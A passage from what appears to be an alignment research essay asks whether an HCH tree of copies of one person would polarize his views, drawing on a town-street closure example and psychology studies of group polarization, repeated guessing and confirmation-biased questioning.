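Now suppose the root asks several copies for their arguments and combines the lists. One copy misses a given argument with probability 2/3, and all n copies miss it with probability (2/3)ⁿ. The expected number of different arguments on the combined list is 9 × (1 − (2/3)ⁿ), and the expected rating is 3 × (1 − (2/3)ⁿ). Two copies recall five different arguments on average, which gives an expected rating of about +1.7. Five copies recall nearly eight, which raises it to +2.6. With ten copies the expected rating is +2.9, and adding more can't raise it above +3, the rating when the root has all nine arguments.

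This shift appears only if Hugh adds up his arguments. If he goes by their proportion instead, there is no shift, since two out of three is the same fraction as six out of nine.

Adding is sometimes correct. Suppose each argument is a separate piece of evidence that takings will rise or fall, and each multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. Starting from even odds, a copy with two arguments for and one against reaches 60%. The root, with all nine arguments, six for and three against, reaches 77%, which is justified because he has taken more evidence into account. But suppose the nine items are memories of towns that tried a closure, six where residents liked it and three where they didn't, and the question is how often residents like closures. Two thirds is a sensible estimate from either three memories or nine. The extra memories should make Hugh surer of the estimate without raising it,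 so adding them up would be a mistake.

In *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, Hinsz and Davis (1984) varied the number and persuasiveness of arguments and found that each significantly influenced shifts. They concluded that a version of the theory in which people take a weighted average of arguments is incomplete, because it doesn't account for the effect of number. So people don't go purely by proportion, and some shift towards +3 is likely. The result doesn't imply that people add up arguments without limit, and a tenth argument probably counts for less than a second.

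The assumption that every argument is equally likely to come up also matters, perhaps more than the choice between adding up arguments and taking their proportion. Some arguments are obvious and occur to every copy, while others occur to only a few. The table compares four patterns of recall. In each, a copy starts with an average of two arguments for and one against, and the root then combines enough lists to collect every argument that any copy recalled.

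| What each copy recalls | Combined list (for : against) | Rating, if Hugh adds | Share of arguments in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same three arguments | 2 : 1 | stays at +1 | stays at 67% |
| Any three of the nine | 6 : 3 | +1 to +3 | stays at 67% |
| One obvious objection and two of the six arguments for | 6 : 1 | +1 to +5 | 67% to 86% |
| Two obvious arguments for and one of the three objections | 2 : 3 | +1 to −1 | 67% to 40% |

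In the last row, the tree reverses Hugh's lean. He favours the closure because the arguments for it come to mind easily, whereas each copy thinks of only one objection. Different copies think of different objections, so consulting them brings the objections together. The table is an inference from a toy model, but it agrees with Vinokur and Burnstein's finding that attitudes move towards the side with the novel arguments. Whether copies of Hugh polarize therefore depends more on which side's arguments he tends to forget than on how far he leans.

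*Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) objects that both persuasive-arguments theory and social comparison theory predict polarization in every like-minded group that discusses a matter of judgment, regardless of how its members' opinions are spread. The objection is too strong if partial sharing is taken seriously, since the first row of the table is a like-minded group that doesn't shift. In the rival account in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (2017), the spread is essential because the more extreme members of a group find it easier to form a majority with one another, and that majority pulls the consensus towards the extreme. Copies of Hugh would differ in position only because they happened to recall different things, and they can't form a majority anyway, because they never negotiate. If this account were complete, a tree would prevent polarization.

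### Why copies would recall different things

Chance is the most obvious reason copies would recall different things, but the definition of HCH may exclude it. Christiano's J is a function, and an ordinary function always gives the same answer to the same question. If Hugh, at the root, asked five copies the same question, he would get the same list five times. The nine-argument example works only if the randomness that Christiano allows in J is fresh at each call. Without fresh randomness, Hugh would have to ask the copies different questions for them to recall different things.

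Small differences in wording may be enough. In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) studied a well-known problem about a disease, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. People tend to prefer the certain outcome when the problem describes gains and the gamble when it describes equivalent losses. Participants who read the gains version listed arguments for the certain option earlier and more often than those who read the losses version, and this accounted for at least part of the difference in their choices.

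Query theory, the explanation that Wall and colleagues tested, holds that people consider options one after another, and that whatever they think of first makes arguments for the other side harder to retrieve. A copy asked "What would the town gain from closing Mill Street?" would begin with benefits and might run out of time or ideas before he reached the costs. A copy asked what the town would lose might do the reverse. If the root asks only the first question, he gets a one-sided sample of his own opinions. Asking both gets him a wider range of arguments than giving two copies the same wording.

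Subquestions on different topics make the copies' thinking differ more. The node asked about parking on Mill Street recalled furniture shops, which the node asked about walking had no reason to think of. Hugh can also ask for variety directly, for example by telling a copy to leave out the first three arguments that come to mind.

### How much a person gains by asking himself twice

Experiments on repeated guesses give some idea of how much one person's answers vary. In 2008, Edward Vul and Hal Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, similar to the effect of averaging guesses from different people.

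Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study, *Measuring the crowd within again*. Among 471 students who guessed again immediately, averaging the two guesses gave a squared error about 8% lower than that of the first guess. Among 140 who waited three weeks, it was about 10% lower. Vul and Pashler had found a larger benefit from waiting, with a reduction of about 18% after the delay against 8% for immediate guesses. Steegen and colleagues judge the combined evidence on delay to be mixed.

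Averaging two of your own estimates seems to help much less than averaging yours with somebody else's. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, had 101 students at Basel estimate the dates of 40 historical events twice. Some simply estimated again. Before estimating again, others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to decide whether it was too high or too low. The table shows the results of averaging two estimates. The last column shows how often one estimate was too early and the other too late, which is when averaging helps most.

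| First estimate averaged with | Reduction in error (percentage points) | True date fell between the two |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's plain second estimate | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| The same person's estimate after considering why the first was wrong | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another person's estimate | 7.1 | 17.6% |

Herzog and Hertwig assume that people asked the same question twice draw on roughly the same knowledge each time unless something prompts them to do otherwise, as their instruction was meant to. The instruction's advantage is disputed because it depends on how one measures accuracy, but the gap between a second estimate made without it and another person's estimate is large.

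A much bigger data set shows what happens after many guesses. van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed 1.2 million guesses by visitors to Dutch casinos about the number of small objects in a large transparent container. They treat each guess, on a logarithmic scale, as having an error with three parts:

error = μ + u + v,

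where μ is the bias that everyone shares, u is the guesser's personal bias, and v is noise that changes from one guess to the next. Averaging one person's guesses removes only v. Averaging guesses from different people removes u as well. If u has variance τ² and v has variance σ², then endless guesses from one person are as good as guesses from 1 + σ²/τ² people. Personal bias turned out to vary about twice as much as noise, so the formula gives about 1.5. Even an unlimited number of guesses from one person was worth less than one guess from each of two people.

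These experiments were not designed to study opinions, and people don't take sides over the number of objects in a container, so the results should be applied to a tree with caution. They suggest that copies of Hugh would differ from one another, but considerably less than strangers do, and that his personal bias would remain however many copies he consulted. If ten copies all answer within a point of each other, that shows Hugh's answer is steady, but he could easily mistake their agreement for a sign that the answer is right.

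Copies could vary more or less than one person who guesses repeatedly. All copies start from Hugh's state at a single moment, so their answers lack the variation that comes with time. In the casino data, the correlation between a player's first two guesses was above 0.8 when he entered them together and about 0.5 when several weeks had passed. But a player who enters two guesses together remembers the first, which anchors the second. Fresh copies have no earlier guess to remember, so their answers could be more independent than those of a real person asked twice in one afternoon.

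The experiments also bear on what copies should return. If each copy in the nine-argument example returned only his rating, the root would receive a mixture of +3, +1 and −1, whose average approaches +1 as the number of copies grows. Averaging ratings can make Hugh's answer steadier but not more extreme. His answer can become more extreme only if the copies return reasons or the root treats their agreement as further evidence.

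### A pool that nobody can add to or narrow

Ann and Ben moved from +2 to +4 partly because each knew things the other had never heard. The share of arguments in favour also rose, from three out of four to five out of six, because they had the same objection but different reasons for the closure. They would therefore have shifted whether they added up the arguments or went by the proportion in favour. Each additional supporter could have brought more reasons, so an enclave of people can in principle collect every argument anyone has ever made for its side.

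All the arguments in Hugh's tree come from one memory, with no third supporter to add more, so the rating in the nine-argument example stops at +3 whatever the size of the tree. For the same reason, much of this shift may not be due to the tree. Hugh might recall the same nine arguments and reach +3 if he spent a long afternoon thinking alone. In the earlier division of the total movement, the shift would then belong to the part that comes from thinking longer, not the part that the tree's structure adds. The structure would add something only if fresh copies recalled arguments that a tired Hugh, anchored on his first thoughts, would miss.

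Human groups can also forget arguments, which makes their pools of arguments more one-sided over time. Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache modelled this process in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*. According to *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022), their simulated population has 30 arguments for a view and 30 against, but each agent remembers only ten at a time, and recent arguments are easier to remember. Agents are more likely to talk to others with similar opinions, so an agent who remembers slightly more arguments for the view tends to hear further arguments for it, and these displace the objections he remembered. The population can split into two extreme camps even though the arguments are balanced at the start and no agent tries to distance himself from anyone.

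Neither step works in the same way in a tree. A copy can't choose like-minded company, because all the copies are equally like-minded. An objection can't disappear from the tree's memory, because each new copy starts with everything Hugh knows. If the nodes at one level overlook the problem of deliveries, a copy at the next level is as likely to think of it as the first copy was, provided that his question gives him a reason to. Dissenters also can't leave, whereas the members of a human group who like the new direction least may stop coming and take their arguments with them. In the nine-argument example, about 23% of the copies come out against the closure, however enthusiastic the root becomes. The root can ignore their answers or stop asking questions that would produce them, so the pool can still narrow, but only through Hugh's choice of questions.

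The absence of outsiders also has a drawback. Nobody in Hugh's tree can supply objections beyond the three he already knows, whereas the opposed subgroups in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* could give each other new ones. Nobody has a motive to attack the six arguments in favour, either. Proietti draws on psychological evidence that people examine an argument more closely when it contradicts what they believe. In a mixed group, opponents check the arguments on both sides. Copies of Hugh would all look for faults in the same three objections and accept the same six arguments without much thought. If one of them remembered that the side streets are already closed to through traffic, the objection about traffic would fail, and the balance would become six to two, which would raise even the proportion in favour.

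Hugh can imitate an outsider to some extent. Herzog and Hertwig also had people predict the result of a Swiss election twice, once from their own perspective and once from a dissimilar person's, and accuracy improved about as much as in their main experiment. The root could likewise ask a copy to answer as Carla would. The copy might recall objections that Hugh rarely thinks of, but if Hugh has never heard that the buses will have to take a longer route, the copy couldn't report it.

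The mechanism behind persuasive-arguments theory can therefore still operate in a tree, though in a changed form, at least as long as copies recall different things. It draws on a fixed pool of arguments, which limits its effect, and it can run in either direction. The pool may still be badly skewed, because Hugh learned his nine arguments from particular friends and newspapers, and any selection that shaped them happened before anyone asked him about Mill Street.

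Suppose a second tree is made of copies of Carla, whose memory contains six arguments against the closure and three for it, and who adds them up as Hugh does. Alone, Hugh would average +1 and Carla −1, but with large trees they would reach +3 and −3. The gap between them triples, although neither tree contains a false argument or a counting error.

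## Does splitting a question into subquestions stop a shared lean from building up?

In the nine-argument example, every copy of Hugh received the Mill Street question itself. When the root divides the question instead, most copies never learn what their subquestions are for. A copy who doesn't know which conclusion his answer will support can't easily slant it toward the one he favors, so delegation might keep the copies' shared lean from growing.

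The obvious weak point is the Hugh who writes the subquestions. He knows what they are for, and he already leans one way.

### Answering without knowing the purpose

When Ann and Ben discuss Mill Street, each knows which side every argument favours. The copy of Hugh who compares what walkers and drivers spend has no rating of the closure to raise. He doesn't learn what anyone else thinks of it, so social comparison can't influence him. He also has no reason to stop looking once he has found enough support for one side.

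Delegation also keeps the answer to one part of a question from influencing the answer to another. Someone who has just read good news about shop takings may interpret an ambiguous report about wheelchair users more favourably. In a tree, the copy who works on wheelchair users never sees the answer about takings.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* recommends a similar method, the mediating assessments protocol, to companies considering an acquisition or a new product. According to an online summary, *Mediating Assessments Protocol*, managers decide in advance which aspects of the decision need assessing, give each aspect to a different analyst, discuss the assessments one at a time, and only then form an overall view. In an interview reported by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said that an essential purpose of the protocol is "to delay intuition".

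The evidence for the protocol comes mainly from research on hiring. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer gathers information about a candidate and then makes a single overall judgment. Structured interviews, which rate set qualities separately, produce better results. This is evidence by analogy, and it doesn't show how well the protocol works for acquisitions, or how much of the benefit comes from rating qualities separately rather than from asking every candidate about the same things.

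The protocol also targets a somewhat different error from a shared lean. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a chapter of the later book *Noise*, says that the inventors designed the protocol mainly to reduce noise, meaning random variation in judgments. Less noise would leave Hugh's lean in place, because every analyst in the tree is a copy of Hugh and shares it. The protocol instead uses different analysts, whose differing slants may partly cancel.

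The protocol also fixes the list of assessments before anyone begins, whereas Hugh can ask one subquestion, read the answer and then decide what to ask next. Suppose that each answer is equally likely to bring good or bad news about the closure, and that copies vary enough for a second answer to be independent of the first. If Hugh accepts good news at once but asks again after bad news and believes the second copy, he ends up with good news three times out of four, even though every question he asked was fair.

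The nodes can also infer more than this case for delegation assumes, since the copy asked about takings could guess that somebody was considering a closure. The purpose of a narrower question is harder to guess. But even a copy who has no idea of the purpose draws on Hugh's one-sided memory, so his honest answer about takings may be too optimistic.

### Questions that invite one kind of answer

People who test a belief tend to ask questions that would bring out evidence for it. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, gave 58 women at the University of Minnesota a description of a typical extravert or a typical introvert. Each woman chose 12 questions from a list of 26 to find out whether another student fitted the description. Those testing for extraversion chose more of the questions that people normally ask known extraverts, such as what they would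 do to liven up a party. Those testing for introversion chose more questions such as what makes it hard for them to open up to people.

The participants had no stake in the answer, and two remedies failed. In one follow-up, Snyder and Swann told some participants that only 7 of the 30 women in the other student's sorority were extraverts, and told the rest that 23 were. Both groups understood the difference but chose much the same questions. In another follow-up, they offered $25 for the most revealing set of questions, which also had no detectable effect. Only two of the 30 competitors planned to ask equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions, and one of those two won the $25.

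Another experiment is more directly relevant to what a tree returns. Twenty interviewers tested whether a student was extraverted, and twenty others tested whether a student was introverted. Each interviewer questioned a different student, and the researchers had asked the students to be informative and candid. Twelve judges then heard recordings of only the answers. They rated the students whom interviewers had tested for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than the others. This difference could arise without anyone lying, because most people have been outgoing on some occasions and shy on others and can truthfully give examples of either.

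Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, reexamined those 40 interviews and found that the students accepted the premise of a leading question 97% of the time. Whether they had the trait made little difference.

Swann and colleagues found that listeners took answers at face value even when they knew the questions had been chosen at random. They played recorded interviews to 198 men and told some of them that the interviewer had drawn her questions from a fishbowl, so the questions reflected nothing about the woman answering them. Among the men who knew this and heard both questions and answers, those who heard her answer extravert questions rated her 4.76 for extraversion on a seven-point scale, while those who heard her answer introvert questions rated her 3.81.

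Unlike these listeners, who were bystanders, Hugh writes the questions himself and might remember how one-sided they were, but that may not protect him. Snyder and Swann cite earlier work by Swann in which people who had tested a belief about someone in conversation later considered it confirmed.

Leading questions may also carry a lean down the tree. Some of Swann and colleagues' listeners heard only the questions but still judged the woman to have the trait the interviewer was asking about, apparently because they assumed the interviewer had grounds for asking. The effect disappeared when the listeners learned about the fishbowl. Similarly, a copy of Hugh who receives "Why do shops do better when cars leave?" may assume that they do. He knows the asker is another Hugh, but not whether that Hugh has seen evidence or only has a hunch.

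### When a one-sided question is a good one

Critics of the 1978 experiments objected that participants had to choose questions from a ready-made list. In reply, Swann and Giuliano (1987), in *Confirmatory Search Strategies in Social Interaction*, had 49 students write five questions of their own for each trait. The students again favoured the trait they were testing for, but less consistently. When testing for extraversion, they wrote an average of 3.5 questions aimed at finding extraversion and 0.5 aimed at finding introversion. When testing for introversion, they still wrote more questions aimed at finding extraversion (2.3) than introversion (0.8).

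The students' own questions were also milder than those on the 1978 list. They asked whether someone would be inclined to liven up a party, and a shy person can answer no to that. *Why and under what circumstances is a hypothesis-consistent testing strategy preferred* (1998) likewise reports that interviewers favoured questions matching their expectation, but chose more diagnostic questions, whose answers depend on whether the expectation is true, than leading ones. Interviewers favoured matching questions most when their goal was to show empathy. Hugh doesn't have that reason, since he doesn't need to put a copy of himself at ease.

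Certainty also seems to matter, contrary to the 1978 results. Swann and Giuliano told 68 students that a personality test had classified a person as an extravert or an introvert, and described the test as either very accurate or nearly worthless. Each student then chose eight questions from a balanced list of 20. Students who trusted the test chose an average of 4.7 questions aimed at confirming the classification and 3.3 aimed at confirming the opposite. Students who distrusted it chose the two kinds about equally, 3.9 and 4.1. Hugh's mild lean might therefore produce fairly balanced subquestions, while a convinced Hugh would ask for support and also start from a higher rating. But a mild lean isn't necessarily an uncertain one, since someone can be sure that an idea is only slightly good.

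A more basic objection is that looking for support for a belief can be a sensible way to find out that it is wrong. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, define a positive test as examining cases where a belief predicts that something will happen. They distinguish this from bias because a positive test can fail.

Suppose that 100 towns have closed a shopping street and takings rose in 20 of them. Hugh believes that takings rise in towns with good buses and only in those towns. Of the 20 towns with good buses, takings rose in 12, so his rule is wrong about the other eight. It is also wrong about eight of the 80 towns without good buses, where takings rose. He has a 40% chance of finding a counterexample if he examines a town with good buses, but only a 10% chance if he examines one without them.

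More generally, let p be the proportion of cases with the property of interest, and assume that the rule picks out the same proportion. The rule must then wrongly include as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. If m is that proportion, the chances of finding an error are

positive test: m / p, negative test: m / (1 − p).

The positive test is more likely to reveal an error when p is below one half. Klayman and Ha argue that most things people want to predict are uncommon enough for this to hold.

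It fails when the belief is too narrow. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people try to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Many guess that each number must be two more than the last, and test this with examples such as 6, 8, 10. The experimenter says yes every time, because the real rule is any increasing numbers, so they never learn that their guess is wrong. Hugh would make the same mistake if he asked only about towns that closed their streets, and so never learned that takings rose just as much in towns that didn't.

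Klayman and Ha attribute the 1978 results to participants mistaking undiagnostic questions for diagnostic ones, not to positive testing. Extraverts and introverts give similar answers to a question about livening up parties, so the answer is weak evidence of which the person is.

The Mill Street example shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose Hugh again starts at 60% on whether a closure would raise takings. He asks whether any shops gained in a town that tried one, and learns that some did. But some shops gain almost everywhere, say in 95% of towns where total takings rise and 90% of towns where they don't. He should multiply his odds of 3 to 2 by 95/90, which takes him to 61%. If he instead treats the answer as three times as likely when takings rise as when they don't, he goes to 82%.

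Klayman and Ha's defence therefore holds only if Hugh knows how much weight each answer deserves, which may be hardest to judge when he is most convinced. Rusconi et al. (2012) describe experiments in which people with strong prior beliefs tended to ask yes-or-no questions where one answer was more informative, or more common, than the other. If Hugh asks questions to which "yes" is common but means little, and counts every "yes" equally, he will mostly hear support. He might not notice this if he is like the students in Swann and Giuliano's last experiment, who had merely been considering a belief and judged evidence that would support it to be more diagnostic.

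### The same facts divided in two ways

Suppose Hugh remembers six facts about Easton, a neighbouring town that closes its main street on Saturdays. Three support a closure and three count against it. The table shows two ways he could divide the Mill Street question, with his copies' answers in italics.

| Subject | Neutral subquestion | Loaded subquestion |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | How did takings in Easton change? *Cafés gained and furniture shops lost about as much.* | Which shops in Easton took more money? *Mainly the cafés.* |
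| Air | How did pollution change in and around the main street? *It fell there and rose in the side streets.* | How much cleaner did the main street become? *Noticeably cleaner, with far fewer fumes.* |
| Disabled visitors | How did the closure affect disabled visitors? *Crossing the road became easier, but parking is further away.* | What became easier for people in wheelchairs? *Crossing the road.* |

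All six answers are true, and each fully answers its question. Suppose Hugh starts at his unaided +2, then moves up one point for each fact in favour and down one for each fact against. With the neutral subquestions, he learns three facts on each side and stays at +2, so D is 0. With the loaded subquestions, he learns only the three facts in favour and finishes at +5, so D is 3.

Suppose Carla remembers the same six facts as Hugh but starts at −2. Neutral subquestions leave her at −2. If she asks which shops lost money, where pollution rose and what became harder for disabled visitors, she finishes at −5. The gap between Hugh and Carla grows from 4 points to 10.

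In the earlier comparison, each tree drew on a memory that favoured its own side. Here the argument pool is balanced, and only the subquestions make the sample one-sided. An ordinary discussion is partly protected against this, because a member who remembers the furniture shops can mention them without being asked.

The copy who received the loaded question about shops could also have mentioned the ones that did badly. He probably would have if he had known that somebody was deciding about a closure. But he thought the question was about which shops did well, so he had no reason to think the others mattered. Not knowing about the decision keeps him from slanting his answer, but it also keeps him from correcting a slanted question.

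Real questioners are rarely as one-sided as this. If Hugh asked eight questions in the proportions that Swann and Giuliano's confident students chose, and got from each one fact for the side it asked about, the facts in favour would outnumber those against by about 1.4, which by the same rule would move him from +2 to +3.4. That is still a considerable shift to get from a balanced memory, though the rule probably overstates it by giving the eighth fact as much weight as the first.

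### What bureaucracies suggest

Large organizations also divide questions and pass reports upwards, often with poor results. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and expects it to fail for the same reasons as real ones. He argues that superiors can't specify what they want precisely enough to cover every situation, so their subordinates make many judgment calls and often solve the wrong problem, even when they mean well. He adds that people rarely find good new ways to split a problem into parts that others can work on separately.

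One reply is that a bureaucracy fails because subordinates have to follow orders, whereas each Hugh in a tree reads the reports and makes up his own mind. Wentworth disagrees, arguing that subordinates have a good deal of freedom in practice, and that some organizations, such as intelligence services, exist largely to inform the person at the top but don't work noticeably better than the rest. The reply also does little to address leaning subquestions, because however carefully Hugh weighs the reports about Easton, he can't consider the furniture shops if no report mentions them.

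Another reply is that employees have interests of their own and may exaggerate their successes or hide their mistakes. Economic explanations of why organizations are inefficient usually assume such conflicts. Copies of Hugh all want the same thing, so they have no reason to mislead the asker for private gain. Wentworth answers that, in his experience, companies of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He adds that people tend to play down evidence against their own answers by reflex, which copies would do too.

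Shared aims remove something that makes real organizations worse, but they don't prevent one-sided questions. Snyder and Swann's participants had nothing to gain from either answer, and they still asked such questions when they could win money for accuracy.

Wentworth's argument is about whether HCH would give good answers at all, and is not by itself a reason to expect polarization. If copies misunderstood Hugh's questions in random directions, their errors would make the root's answer less reliable without pushing it further towards +5. Poor delegation would strengthen the lean only if the errors favoured the side Hugh already supports, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments on questioning.

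Defenders of HCH also point out that the tree has labour to spare. Hugh could use most of it for checking, by sending the whole question to several groups of copies, having others criticise the results, and asking a copy which questions he has missed. Wentworth objects that the copy who lists the missing questions is another Hugh, with the same blind spots. This objection is strong where Hugh doesn't know that a consideration exists, but weaker in the Easton example, where every copy knows about the furniture shops and only needs a question to remind him of them.

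### From the answers to the questions

Splitting a question blocks part of the usual shift. A copy who can't tell what his answer is for can't adjust it to match other people's views of the closure, and good news about one part of the question can't affect his judgment of another. This protection is more reliable when the subquestion is narrower.

In a like-minded group, the arguments that come up are the ones members remember. In a tree, they depend largely on which subquestions Hugh asks, so the lean can build up even if every copy answers honestly. The lean is also hard to spot, because someone who checked the answers one by one would find nothing wrong with any of them. They would have to read the questions together and look for what was left out.

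Hugh can reduce the problem with little effort. He can write his full list of subquestions before reading any answers, as the mediating assessments protocol requires, and ask how something changed instead of how it improved. He can also borrow from a variant of Wason's task described by Klayman and Ha, in which the experimenters used the label DAX for numbers that fitted the rule and MED for all others, instead of answering yes or no. People then treated MED as a second rule with its own examples to look for, and solved the problem much more often. Hugh could similarly treat "keep Mill Street open to cars" as a proposal in its own right, and look for support for it as eagerly as he does for the closure. But HCH doesn't require him to do any of this, and the people in the experiments seldom balanced their questions when they were confident.

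An experiment could measure how much of a tree's shift comes from the choice of questions. Hugh and Carla would each write a list of subquestions, then answer the Mill Street question using the replies to the other's list. With the six facts about Easton and the same point-for-each-fact rule, Hugh would fall from +2 to −1 and Carla would rise from −2 to +1. If real people moved outwards with their own lists but inwards with each other's, the choice of questions would explain much of the shift. If they moved outwards with either list, the cause would more likely be how they read the answers.

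## Does the lack of an audience remove the pressure to shift?

At a meeting about Mill Street, Hugh would see his neighbours' faces and hear how strongly they support the closure. He might also start to think of himself as one of the people who want a cleaner town. Any of these could push him towards a stronger view even if nobody offered a new argument. A node has no group around it, so a tree may seem free of social pressure.

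But a meeting combines three things that researchers can separate:

- **Being watched.** Other people see or hear what someone says and may think better or worse of him for it.
- **Knowing where others stand.** He learns how strongly they hold the view that he is about to state.
- **Feeling part of a group.** He sees himself as one of them and takes their outlook as a guide to his own.

Hugh has almost no audience at a node, since only the Hugh who asked the question reads his answer. He also rarely learns what other copies think of the closure, because most of them answer narrower questions, although he can always ask a copy for his view of it. It is less clear whether Hugh could feel part of a group of Hughs.

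### Taking a meeting apart

In *Effects of Physical Separation of Group Members Upon Group Risk Taking*, Kogan and Wallach (1965) tested whether group members need to see one another to shift towards risk. They divided 96 male undergraduates into five-person groups, put each member in a separate booth, and let them talk only over an intercom. The students first answered twelve questions about risky choices on their own, then discussed them. Half the groups had to reach agreement. Both halves shifted towards risk, much as earlier face-to-face groups had.

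People therefore don't need to be visible to polarize, but the experiment didn't remove the audience completely, because participants on the intercom could still hear enthusiasm or doubt in their listeners' voices.

If people shifted only to impress their group, the shift should disappear when they answer privately. Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1963), in *Group Decision-Making Under Risk of Aversive Consequences*, emphasised to participants that taking risks could bring them physical pain and cost them money. Groups still agreed on riskier choices than their members had made alone, and the members' later private decisions were riskier too. Privacy has more effect on simple conformity. Sunstein describes an experiment in which the researchers' confederates gave wrong answers to an easy question. Participants who saw themselves as part of the confederates' group conformed far less often when they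 answered in private.

An audience can therefore change what people say without changing what they believe, but group polarization seems to involve a change that lasts after the audience has gone. These results don't rule out that the audience helped start that change.

Other experiments separated learning people's positions from hearing their arguments. In *The Roles of Information, Discussion, and Consensus in Group Risk Taking*, groups that reached a consensus without discussion ended near their initial average. Groups that discussed the choices without having to agree shifted towards risk about as clearly as groups that discussed them and reached a consensus. The researchers concluded that discussion is both necessary and sufficient for the shift. However, Teger and Pruitt's participants shifted after only seeing one another's positions, which is evidence that discussion isn't necessary.

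In a 1971 experiment, Myers, Wong and Murdoch compared the two ingredients directly (*Discussion arguments, information about others' responses, and risky shift*). Thirty small groups of students considered six dilemmas, three that usually make groups bolder and three that usually make them more cautious. For each dilemma, students chose the lowest chance of success, out of ten, at which they would recommend the risky option. Some groups then took turns around a circle stating their choices. Others discussed the arguments for three minutes without revealing their choices, and the rest did both. The table shows the sum of the average shift towards boldness on the first three dilemmas and the average shift towards caution on the other three.

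| What the group did | Total shift (chances in ten) |
|---|---|
| Stated choices only | 0.33 |
| Discussed arguments only | 0.96 |
| Stated choices, then discussed arguments | 0.53 |

All three shifts were statistically significant, but the differences between them were not, so the experiment can't show that arguments matter more than positions. It does show that a group can shift when its members know little about one another's exact positions, since students in the arguments-only groups guessed one another's original choices only slightly better than chance. Students in the groups that stated their choices did so aloud in front of one another, so even the small shift in those groups may have depended partly on an audience.

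Myers and colleagues also tested a more specific prediction of social comparison theory. If people shift because they discover that they are less bold than they thought, those who believed they were furthest ahead of their peers should shift most. On the bold dilemmas, students initially thought they were bolder than their peers, accepting about 3.4 chances in ten of success on average but guessing that other students would want about 4.5. After allowing for differences in the students' own starting choices, Myers and colleagues found almost no relationship between how far ahead students thought they were and how much they shifted.

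Hugh may have a similar illusion about Mill Street, believing that he supports the closure more strongly than most of his neighbours do. A meeting could correct him, but his copies can't, because they share his belief. The competition to stay ahead of other people therefore can't begin inside a tree. Hugh may still want to think of himself as someone who cares about clean air, but the unaided Hugh would want that too, so the wish adds nothing to D unless something in the tree strengthens it.

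### Groups that meet by computer

Discussions by computer seem closer to a tree than meetings do, because text hides faces and voices. Several early studies found more polarization in these discussions than in meetings, which would be surprising if polarization depended mainly on an audience. *Using SIDE to investigate group interaction in a realistic computer-mediated context* cites a 1991 report by Sproull and Kiesler that opinions moved further towards extremes in computer groups than in groups that met in person. Researchers at first suggested that people felt less restrained when they couldn't see one another, which would also explain why they sent more insults.

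*Group Polarization and Computer-Mediated Communication* (2002) reports two laboratory experiments on which missing cue was responsible for increased polarization. In the first, everyone's identity was known. Replacing speech with typing had no clear effect on polarization, but preventing people from seeing one another increased it. The second experiment confirmed these results and found that anonymity also increased polarization, even when people sat in the same room.

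The researchers suggest that people with a weaker sense of one another's presence produced more new arguments and tried harder to outdo one another. Neither explanation applies easily to a tree, because new arguments could come only from Hugh's own memory, and he would have to know his rivals' positions to outdo them.

Later results are less consistent. Suh (2015) assigned 200 Korean students to 40 groups that discussed by computer, with or without webcams, and either anonymously or with their names and photographs displayed. Webcams made no significant difference. Anonymity reduced students' sense that others were present, but that sense did not predict polarization, which contradicts the explanation from 2002.

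Anonymity itself had a strong effect when individual students were analyzed (a path coefficient of 0.57), but a small and non-significant one when whole groups were analyzed (0.10). The individual analysis treats students as independent, although members of the same group influence one another, so it may overstate how certain the result is. Suh also notes that a webcam may be a poor substitute for sitting opposite someone.

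El-Shinnawy and Vinze (1998), in *Polarization and Persuasive Argumentation*, analysed transcripts of meetings held in person and through group decision software. They found that the medium's effect on polarization and on the persuasive arguments people used depended on the task. Suh lists El-Shinnawy's 1998 work as showing less polarization through the software than in person. A broader review, *An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research*, covers 145 experiments that measured many kinds of outcomes, and reports that the most common result was no difference between such software and in-person meetings.

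Together, these studies give little reason to expect distance alone to have a reliable effect in either direction. They are evidence against treating a node's isolation as a safeguard in itself, but they don't show that isolation would make a tree more extreme. In computer groups, different people still answer the same question and read one another's views as the discussion develops.

### Why anonymity can strengthen a group

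Another explanation for the larger shifts, from social psychologists, is that anonymity increases the group's influence. When people can't see what makes the others distinctive, they may start to see everyone, including themselves, mainly as members of a group. They then rely more on what they take to be the group's view. *Group Identity, Social Influence and Collective Action Online* (Spears and Postmes, 2013) reviews the evidence for this explanation.

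An earlier idea from the psychologists John Turner and Margaret Wetherell explains why that view may be more extreme than the average. People judge a group's typical position partly by what distinguishes the group from others, so they don't equate it with the group's average. In Sunstein's summary, a member represents the group better the less he differs from other members and the more he differs from outsiders.

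One way to quantify this is to divide each member's average distance from outsiders by his average distance from fellow members. Suppose three supporters of the Mill Street closure rate it +1, +2 and +3, and compare themselves with two lukewarm neighbours who rate it 0 and +1.

| Supporter's rating | Average distance from outsiders | Average distance from other supporters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
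| +1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| +2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| +3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |

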